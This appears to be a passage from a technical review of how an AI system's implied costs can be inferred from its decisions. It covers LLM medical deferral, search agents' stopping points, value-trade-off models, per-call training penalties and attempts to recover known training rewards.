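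Yamin and colleagues added random noise that changed the stated probabilities by about 10% on average, and the implied cost ratios under the basic prompt typically moved by no more than 2.5%. Random errors therefore have little effect on the inferred costs, but a consistent bias could have a much larger one. In the worked example, the observer inferred that deferring costs a fifth as much as a false positive because the model stopped deferring at a stated 80%. If the model was actually acting on a belief of 90%, the correct figure is a tenth.

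### Reported costs and implied costs

The researchers asked the models to report their costs, which is much simpler than inferring them. The reported costs explained the models' decisions poorly, accounting for only 28% to 60% of them even when the researchers asked about a specific patient. All the models reported a higher cost for false negatives, relative to false positives, than their diagnoses implied.

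Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models can't accurately describe the costs behind their decisions. Their prompt doesn't quite test this, because it asks what the relative costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions. A model could give a sensible answer about medicine without describing its own behaviour, just as a doctor might recommend more caution than they practise. Even so, an observer who used the models' answers instead of the costs implied by their decisions would have predicted those decisions badly.

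### Stating the costs in the prompt

An operator might instead tell the model which costs to use. In the prompt, Yamin and colleagues specified costs for false positives, false negatives and deferring. They then re-estimated the costs implied by the model's answers and compared them with the specified ones.

The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 at high effort was the most likely to land near the target, meaning that its ratio moved 80% to 120% of the way there. GPT-5 at minimal effort tended to fall short, while Llama tended to overshoot. The ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5 at high effort and 25% at minimal effort, and most often for DeepSeek-R1.

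This is a problem for the earlier proposal to separate an agent's beliefs from its costs by adding known prices and penalties, because the proposal relies on the agent taking them at face value. Stating the costs also appears to change the models' beliefs. When the researchers repeated the basic question about probability, the models' answers typically varied by 0.09 to 0.11. When they added costs to the question, the answers differed from the original ones by 0.11 to 0.22, and Llama's changed the most.

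Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found similar problems in small open models, on a simpler task with no option to defer. With only two actions, a model should act when the probability of the event is at least

$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Suppose that giving a student unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support is worthwhile once the chance of dropping out reaches 9.1%. The researchers used 200 cases from 20 datasets and described each of five pairs of costs in eight ways, such as an insurance decision or a bet. The small models acted against their stated probabilities, and they changed those probabilities when costs were included, even though the evidence was the same. Training them to keep their original probability and choose the action with the lowest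 expected cost made them much more coherent, even in subjects the training hadn't covered.

### Deferring compared with searching

A search agent keeps looking, and a medical model defers, when neither answer is safe enough. The medical model defers while the probability lies between two limits, just as Wald's test continues sampling while the evidence lies between two limits. One of the prompts describes deferral as waiting for further testing.

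When a model defers, the case ends without further testing, so deferring has a single fixed cost. But when a search agent continues, it incurs the cost of a call and then faces another decision with more evidence.

Suppose an observer applied the deferral model to the document agent that answers at a lead of two, treating each decision to continue as a deferral. The agent continues when its chance of being wrong is 30% and answers when it is 15.5%. The observer would infer that deferring costs between 0.155 and 0.30 of an error, although a call costs the agent only 0.04. The inferred cost is much higher because it also includes the cost of later calls and the chance that the final answer is wrong.

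Another difference is that the model was asked whether it *could* make a decision, and the basic prompt mentioned no drawback to saying no. The model might have said no because of its view about when it is proper to give a diagnosis, without weighing any costs. The search agents with the broken tool were in a similar position when nobody had told them that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

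### Rational-inattention tests on AI systems

Other researchers have tried to infer costs without asking for probabilities. They used the NIAS and NIAC tests, which check whether any set of costs could make a decision maker's answers optimal in several environments.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied the tests to neural networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They used 20 versions of each network in place of environments with different stakes. The versions were trained for different lengths of time, from 10 to 200 passes through the training images. All five network designs passed, by a large margin according to the researchers.

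However, the test is easy to pass, because a group of classifiers passes as long as each label a network gives is more likely to be right than any other single label. As in the example with two environments and unknown stakes, assuming that a network has more to gain from being right can always explain its higher accuracy. That explanation is hard to take literally here. The network with 10 passes of training was less accurate because the researchers stopped training it early, not because accuracy was worth less to it.

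The recovered utilities were unstable too. For the VGG16 design, classifying a truck correctly was worth about 120 times as much as classifying a ship correctly. When Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy reduced the size of the training steps every 30 passes instead of every 20, ships became worth about 12 times as much as trucks. The dataset has equally many images of each, so there is no obvious reason for either preference. Many sets of utilities fit the data equally well, and the researchers reported the one with the smallest total. The reversal may come from this choice rather than from a change in the network.

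Their prediction test was more successful. They trained networks on images with 11 levels of added noise, estimated utilities for each level, and used these to predict accuracy at the levels halfway between. For each class and design, the average error was at most 5.9 percentage points, so the estimates can summarise behaviour well enough to predict accuracy between nearby noise levels. But accuracy probably changes smoothly with noise, so averaging the accuracies at the two neighbouring levels might have worked just as well. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy don't make that comparison.

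Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) applied the same tests to agents built on language models in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, which first appeared in 2024. In one example, an agent based on Llama rated how hateful texts were on a six-level scale. From 200 pairs of true levels and ratings, they recovered a utility for every combination of true level and rating. Ratings at or near the true level had the highest utilities, and the highest of all was for correctly identifying the most hateful texts.

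Jain and Krishnamurthy say that the agent behaves like a decision maker that weighs the value of a right answer against the cost of attention. The example shows that the agent usually rated texts correctly, but it gives little further support for this claim. Six levels and six ratings make 36 combinations, which had fewer than six observations each on average. The example also doesn't use the utilities to predict ratings of new texts.

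### Honesty against kindness

Cognitive scientists also have models of how people trade one goal against another, which can be fitted to AI systems. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks a speaker for an opinion. The speaker privately rates the cake between one and five stars, and the language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

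The cognitive model gives each remark $u$ a total utility when the speaker's true opinion is $s$:

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u,s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The three parts are how well the remark conveys the speaker's true opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it gives the impression the speaker wants to make, such as seeming honest or kind. The weights $\omega$ show how much each part matters. As in the medical experiments, the researchers needed to know how the language model understood the situation before they could infer what it valued, so they asked it separately whether each remark would be a true description of a cake with a given number of stars.

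Telling the language models to be informative or to make the listener feel good shifted the estimates in the expected directions, and by more than in people given the same goals. Without such instructions, allowing a small amount of reasoning shifted the impression the models aimed to give toward honesty, by 0.23 on a scale from 0 (kind) to 1 (honest).

Murthy and colleagues also tested the fitted model on answers they hadn't used for fitting. Its mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. This shows that the fitted weights describe more than chance variation, although random weights are an easy standard to beat. The test covered the same prompts, goals and reasoning settings as the original data, so it doesn't show that the weights would predict choices in a new kind of conversation.

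The study gives another reason not to infer a model's training reward from its behaviour. Murthy and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, on two sets of feedback with two training methods, and estimated the weight each model put on different values as training went on. The feedback had some effect, but Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, whichever feedback and method they used. Two models can therefore learn from identical feedback and still show different values because they differed before training.

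The researchers acknowledge that their model assumes goals drawn from studies of people, and that other goals might describe language models better. An observer of search agents has the same problem, because an observer who uses a model with only two costs will attribute all behaviour to those costs.

### Whether implied costs are preferences

Do these costs and weights belong to the AI system, or are they only a convenient summary of its answers? One philosophical position, called interpretationism, makes this largely a question of prediction. As *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) explains it, a system has certain beliefs and desires if its actions are predicted well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, an implied cost that predicts well is a real preference, even if nothing inside the model resembles a calculation of costs. (Armstrong and Mindermann's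 argument shows why the assumption of rationality matters, since without it almost any preferences could fit.)

Others argue that language models are too incoherent for this kind of inference, because they can choose contradictory actions when the same problem is described differently. If so, the costs implied by a model's answers describe how it behaved under one prompt and don't reveal a stable utility.

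The two sides would expect different results when something about the task changes. Yamin and colleagues tested this in their medical experiments by predicting how much the total cost of a model's decisions would fall when the prompt stated a set of costs. They assumed that the model would adopt the stated costs and keep its beliefs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. The implied costs therefore helped predict behaviour under a new prompt, but they left most of the variation unexplained.

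A similar prediction about beliefs failed. If a model's costs are stable, giving it the true probability of illness should help most where its own estimate had led to high-cost mistakes. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. Stating the probability in the prompt had changed the models' implied costs as well as their beliefs, and they acted as though deferring had a higher cost than before.

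Yamin and colleagues also report much higher correlations, 0.91 for stated costs and 0.75 for true probabilities, after re-estimating the costs under each changed prompt. These correlations show that a cost function can describe a model's choices under each prompt. They aren't evidence that the costs are stable, because the re-estimated costs come from the same decisions they are supposed to predict.

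*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gives some support to the first side. Models decided whether to accept contracts that they might fail to complete, and their choices were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. The utility functions fitted to these choices always rose with profit. This is a minimal requirement for rationality, but a model that ignored its own estimates could easily have failed to meet it.

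Other experiments changed details that shouldn't have mattered. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models were more likely to choose a safe sum of money if it was in the currency that people had chosen, even though the people's choice didn't show that they preferred that currency. The standardised effect was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the amount of money. The models copied people less when copying cost more, so they were responding to the payoffs. But an observer who didn't know about the people's choice could have mistaken this copying for a strong preference between currencies.

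*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) reports that background text can steer models' decisions. The models made everyday choices at work, such as whether to check something once more, and each choice was paired with accounts of good or bad experiences, such as reliable deliveries or product defects. Some of this influence may be reasonable, because an account of defects can be evidence that checking is worthwhile. But this means the documents a search agent reads could change how cautious it is as well as what it believes about the question.

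Some changes in implied costs are compatible with a stable utility. Missing heart disease is worse than missing colic, so a model should have different costs in the two tasks. A new version of a model is a different system, and can have different preferences without either version being incoherent. A change counts against a stable utility when it occurs within one version and one task, and the prompt gives the model no reason to weigh errors differently. The failed prediction about true probabilities is the clearest example, and it is stronger evidence against stable costs than the correlation of 0.56 is for them.

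The evidence so far supports using implied costs to predict a model's behaviour under conditions close to those in which they were measured, but not treating them as preferences that carry over to a new prompt. A stronger test would estimate costs from one wording of a task, use them to predict individual decisions under another wording, and check whether the predictions are more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that the model will repeat its most common choice.

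## Evidence from agents trained under known costs

An outsider who infers a commercial agent's costs can't check the estimate, because the training reward is secret. Researchers who train their own agents often publish the reward, including any penalty for each tool call. Anyone can then compare the cost implied by the agent's stopping points with the cost the researchers imposed.

### How a training reward puts a price on searching

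When only right answers earn a reward, searching is free, so an agent that maximised the reward would continue for as long as another search could help, up to any limit in the harness. Researchers who want shorter searches can subtract a fixed amount for each call:

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{right}\} - \lambda N$$

Here $N$ is the number of calls and $\lambda$ is the penalty for one call, as a fraction of the reward for a right answer. If training works perfectly, $\lambda$ is the agent's cost ratio. The document agent's reward has this form, with $\lambda = 0.04$.

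*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) penalizes an agent by $\lambda \bar c/\Delta$ each time it consults a stronger model, where $\bar c$ is the mean cost of a consultation and $\Delta$ is the mean spending per task if the agent consults at every opportunity. If a task has ten equally expensive opportunities and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the penalty for each consultation is 0.02 of the reward for solving a task.

Another option is to shrink the reward with each call:

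$$R = \gamma^N\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{right}\}$$

Discounting the reward by a factor $\gamma$ for each call makes the cost of a call depend on the agent's chance of success. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a call that teaches the agent nothing lowers its expected reward by 0.042 when it has an 84.5% chance of being right and by 0.025 when it has a 50% chance. On a hopeless question, a call doesn't lower the expected reward at all, so the agent has no reason to give up. An observer who assumed a constant cost per call would therefore be fitting the wrong model, even if the agent maximised its reward perfectly.

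Some training methods reward tool calls instead of penalizing them. According to *ATLAS* (2026), StepTool rewards each call based on whether it worked and whether it contributed to the task.

### Which part of the system decides to stop

An implied cost belongs to whatever makes the decision to stop, which isn't always the language model that does the searching.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained a separate model to decide when a simulated doctor has asked a patient enough questions. One model asks the questions, the trained model reads the conversation and decides whether to stop, and a third model gives the diagnosis. The stated aim is to maximise

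$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t = \text{stop}\}\;r(x, y_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the decision at step $t$ and $r(x,y_t)$ scores the answer $y_t$ to problem $x$. This is the shrinking reward again, but the training examples don't use $\gamma$. To make them, the researchers looked for a question that raised the success rate of the diagnosis by at least 50%. They then replaced it with a question that left the success rate below 30%. They labelled the original conversation "stop" and the altered one "continue", and had GPT-4o write a reason for each label. The two conversations are equally long, so the model can't learn to tell them apart by length.

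CaRT chose better stopping points than the untrained model or a model trained on ordinary examples. The model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as a conversation went on, regardless of what the patient had said. On 200 dermatology cases unlike those in training, both comparison models did worse than asking a fixed number of questions. CaRT still did better than asking a fixed number, though by a smaller margin than on familiar cases.

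CaRT did not impose a cost per question, so there is no known value to recover. One version received further training with a reward of +1 for stopping when the success rate was at least 50% or continuing when it was lower, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the success rate is 55% and another question would raise it to 95%. This reward favours stopping, as if a question cost more than 0.40 of a right diagnosis. If the success rate is stuck at 30%, the same reward favours asking questions forever, as if they had no cost, so no constant cost per question explains both cases.

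In DeepControl, the language model itself decides when to stop, but it had help during training. Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, gave any model that answered the reward

$$R = \max(F_1,\,0.1) - \min(0.2\,V,\,0.4)$$

where $F_1$ measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and $V$ counts violations such as badly formed tool calls. Searching is free. During training, however, a controller scored each search by how new the results were and how much they raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. After two low-scoring searches in a row, it told the model to stop. If the model tried to stop while its searches were still useful and it was unsure of the correct answer, the controller told it to search once more. Ignoring an instruction counted as a violation. The researchers used the controller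 in 90% of training attempts at first and in none by the end.

With Qwen2.5-7B, DeepControl's average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 9.4 percentage points higher than that of a version of Search-R1 trained from the same kind of instruction-following model. It beat the better version of Search-R1, which started from a base model, by only about 4.7 points.

Xiong and colleagues also changed the stopping points of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B after training. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

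| Questions | Last search removed | Model's own stopping point | One more search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 40.1 | 53.3 | 51.8 |
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 40.2 | 38.1 |

These figures give a rough estimate of the implied cost of a search. On HotpotQA, the last search added 10.8 points of accuracy, so it was worth making if it cost less than 0.108 of the value of a right answer. One more search would have lowered accuracy, so stopping was better even if searches cost nothing. The implied cost is therefore between 0 and 0.108. This range includes the imposed cost of zero, but it is wide enough to include a cost of 0.1 as well. Because the range comes from averages over many questions, it can't show whether the model stopped at the right point on each one.

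CAM-DF puts the decision in the harness. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, designed it to choose how many tools an agent may use before the agent starts work. It goes down a ranked list of tools and picks a cutoff, with the payoff

$$U = \mathbf{1}\{\text{all required tools included}\} - \lambda \sum_j c_j$$

where $c_j$ is the cost of each included tool. If $\lambda$ is 0.12 and the next tool costs one unit, adding it and then stopping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of having every required tool by at least 12 percentage points. When a task needs two more tools, the first adds nothing by itself. CAM-DF therefore learns to compare the current list with the best longer one, and its training gives more weight to mistakes that lose more payoff.

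On 67 customer-service tasks in which every tool cost the same, CAM-DF earned an average payoff of 0.400. A method that predicted whether the current list of tools was sufficient earned 0.352, and one that always included the same number of tools earned 0.277. The best possible cutoffs, chosen with hindsight, would have earned 0.513. CAM-DF beat the prediction method in all 25 combinations of price and variation in tool costs, but its lead over the fixed-number method shrank or disappeared at the highest prices. In live use, CAM-DF gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the seven tools for looking up information. The agent completed 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

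The researchers know $\lambda$ here, but it is the cost that CAM-DF uses, not the language model's own. The model can't call a tool that CAM-DF has left out, so an observer who attributed the model's short searches to the model's own costs would be measuring the harness instead.

Other add-ons also respond to prices. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gate that asks a language model for advice only when

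$$\hat\Delta_t - \beta_t \ge \kappa$$

where $\hat\Delta_t$ is the estimated benefit of the advice, $\beta_t$ is a margin subtracted from the estimate, and $\kappa$ is the price. The researchers ran the gate at six prices from 0 to 0.05, and it asked for less advice as the price rose. But an observer who knew the estimates and not the margin would infer a price of $\kappa + \beta_t$, which is too high whenever the margin is positive.

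They ran the gate again at each price because rescoring one old run can't show how behaviour depends on price. *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) also varied a price, in this case per token. Over the range of prices, the average number of model calls fell by 56% on one set of mathematics problems and by 36% on another.

### The same reward can produce different stopping rules

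In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) ran the closest existing experiment to a test of cost recovery. They trained Qwen3-8B under several costs, which they stated in the prompt. The model had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test one of three features of the format at a time, or run its code and see whether it worked. Each test or run shrank the final reward. Depending on the task, one run cost as much as half a test, one test, two tests or four.

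A model that weighs these costs should change its approach. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.75 and the model has a 67% chance of guessing each feature correctly. It could test all three features before running the code, or run the code first and test them only if that fails. When a run costs half a test, running first is worth 0.48 and testing first 0.37. When a run costs four tests, running first is worth 0.125 and testing first 0.133. (This assumes that a failed run teaches the model nothing.)

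The trained model always tested before running the code for the first time, at all four cost ratios. Training had raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.259 but hadn't taught it to run the code first when the cost of doing so was low. An observer judging by its first move would conclude that running code had a high cost for it, whatever cost the researchers had set.

Ding and colleagues trained another copy with the same reward but included the estimated probability of each format in the prompt. This copy adapted to the costs and earned an average reward of 0.268. The first copy may therefore have failed because it didn't know how likely its guesses were to be right, rather than because it couldn't weigh costs. Knowing the probabilities also helped Qwen3-8B without training. In a simpler game of finding a prize in one of three boxes, its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625 when it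 knew them, close to the 0.649 earned by the researchers' reference strategy.

In DeepControl, Qwen2.5-3B trained with a controller's help averaged 1.6 searches on Natural Questions and 2.4 on HotpotQA. Trained without the controller, it averaged 2.0 and 1.8. Neither version was penalized for searching, yet only the one trained with the controller searched more on HotpotQA, whose questions need more evidence.

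The learning algorithm also affects what an agent learns. Xiong and colleagues got an average accuracy of 41.1% with PPO and 27.9% with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. They suggest that when nearly all the attempts fail under GRPO, small differences in penalties can largely determine what the model learns. If so, a penalty can influence training on hard questions much more than its size in the reward formula suggests.

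Training sometimes teaches a model to respond sensibly to a penalty. *Translate-R1* (2026) describes a model trained with a penalty of 0.1 for using a translation tool. The model used the tool less for common languages than for rarer ones, and the same pattern appeared in nine languages that weren't in its training. For two invented languages, which it couldn't have known, it used the tool almost as often as a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model had learned when it needed help. But every version trained with a penalty had the same one, so the results can't show whether an observer could have inferred that it was 0.1 and not, say, 0.05.

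### Settings added after training

A deployed agent's stopping points also depend on settings unrelated to its training, such as OpenAI's adjustable effort levels and its cap on tool calls in deep research. The same model, trained with the same reward, can therefore stop at very different points for two customers.

Stopping at the cap gives almost no evidence about the training reward. The effort level is harder to classify because a developer might implement it by adding an instruction to the prompt or by training the model with a different penalty per token at each level. In the second case, the setting would select one of several learned stopping rules, each with its own implied cost.

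The same problem affects habits that seem built into the model. Ding and colleagues note that ChatGPT's deep research always asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches. An outsider can't tell whether the model was rewarded for this in training, copied it from examples, or is following its system prompt.

An outsider can separate some of these influences by changing one setting at a time. If the agent's stopping behaviour stays the same when the call limit, effort level and visible instructions change, the stopping rule more likely comes from the model itself or a hidden prompt. But only someone who controls the training can find out how that rule depends on the reward.

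### Attempts to recover a known reward

Researchers have had some success recovering training rewards from the text that models write. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with each of five known reward models, which are programs that score responses. They then tried to reconstruct each reward by comparing responses from before and after training. The reconstructed and true scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, and they agreed on which of two responses was better in 83.8% to 87.8% of cases.

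Beigi and colleagues then trained new models with the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 rated the new models' responses above those of the originally trained models in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, so the two sets of responses were nearly equal in quality. Several rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers aim for one that explains the change, not necessarily the one used in training.

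In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered rewards from two small models trained to avoid toxic language. These rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. When the smaller model's original training had gone badly, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

These figures are weaker evidence of recovery than they look. In the main experiment, the method learned from sentences already labelled for toxicity, so it was close to training an ordinary toxicity classifier. The recovered rewards classified sentences slightly better than the true reward did, so high accuracy doesn't mean that a recovered reward matches the original. Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight versions of the recovered reward for the smaller model that performed similarly but differed in how strongly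 they rewarded harmless sentences or penalised toxic ones, which is what someone trying to recover the cost of an error needs to know.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) used language models to write reward functions as readable code, based on examples of expert behaviour. They report accurate reward functions for simulated robots, simple grid worlds and tasks on Android phones. In principle, a penalty for each step would be easy to spot in such code.

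None of these studies recovered the price of a search from when an agent stopped. Beigi and colleagues' formula suggests one way to do it. If training balances the reward against staying close to the original model, then ideally

$$\pi_E(\tau|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(\tau|x)\,e^{R(x,\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_E$ are the probabilities of response $\tau$ to prompt $x$ before and after training, $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

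Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer minus $\lambda$ per call. If two searches on the same question both end in the right answer but one makes an extra call, training should lower the log probability of the longer search by $\lambda/\beta$ relative to the shorter one. If two searches make the same number of calls but only one ends in the right answer, training should raise the log probability of that search by $1/\beta$ relative to the other. Dividing the first difference by the second gives $\lambda$, even if $\beta$ is unknown. With $\lambda = 0.04$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the differences are 0.4 and 10.

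This calculation needs a search tool that always returns the same results for the same query, and training that has reached its optimum. It also needs the model from before that training, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial agent.

### How to test cost recovery

No published study appears to have trained agents under several known costs and then recovered those costs from their stopping points. The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train agents that differ only in the penalty for each call, then ask analysts who don't know the penalties to estimate them from the agents' logs.

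The costs set in training should differ enough to change the agents' behaviour, and the test should include sources of different quality. The table shows the lead at which an agent should answer if a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and the agent knows how reliable its documents are.

| Price per call | Documents right 60% of the time | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
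| 0.02 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each price gives a different row, so an analyst could identify these four prices from agents that behaved optimally. With the 90% documents alone, the analyst could not tell the first three prices apart.

Suppose instead that an agent trained at a cost of 0.04 per call, using only documents that were right 70% of the time, had simply learned to wait for a lead of two. It would do the same with all three kinds of document. A lead of two is best for all three when each call costs 0.03, so an analyst might conclude that the agent was weighing a cost of 0.03. Comparing this estimate with the imposed cost of 0.04 would reveal the mistake. Testing the agent on documents that are right 55% of the time would also reveal it, because no single cost makes a lead of two best for both these and the 70% documents.

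The test questions should cover subjects that weren't in the training, since an agent could otherwise have memorised how many searches each kind of question needs. The researchers should tell the agents how reliable the sources are, or let them learn it from feedback. They should train several agents with each reward function, because separate runs can produce different stopping rules. Varying the call limit would reveal any agents that simply wait until their last action to answer.

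Some of the logs should come from agents that don't weigh costs at all, such as one trained to answer after exactly three calls. A good method should show that no cost fits these agents' behaviour across all the conditions. If it assigns them a precise cost anyway, its estimates for the other agents are less trustworthy.

Krishnamurthy's version of the answers-only method requires that only the cost of errors vary, so agents trained with different prices per call don't meet its condition. To test it, the researchers would also have to train each agent with several stated penalties for wrong answers, keep its price per call fixed, and check whether its answers alone show which penalties were larger.
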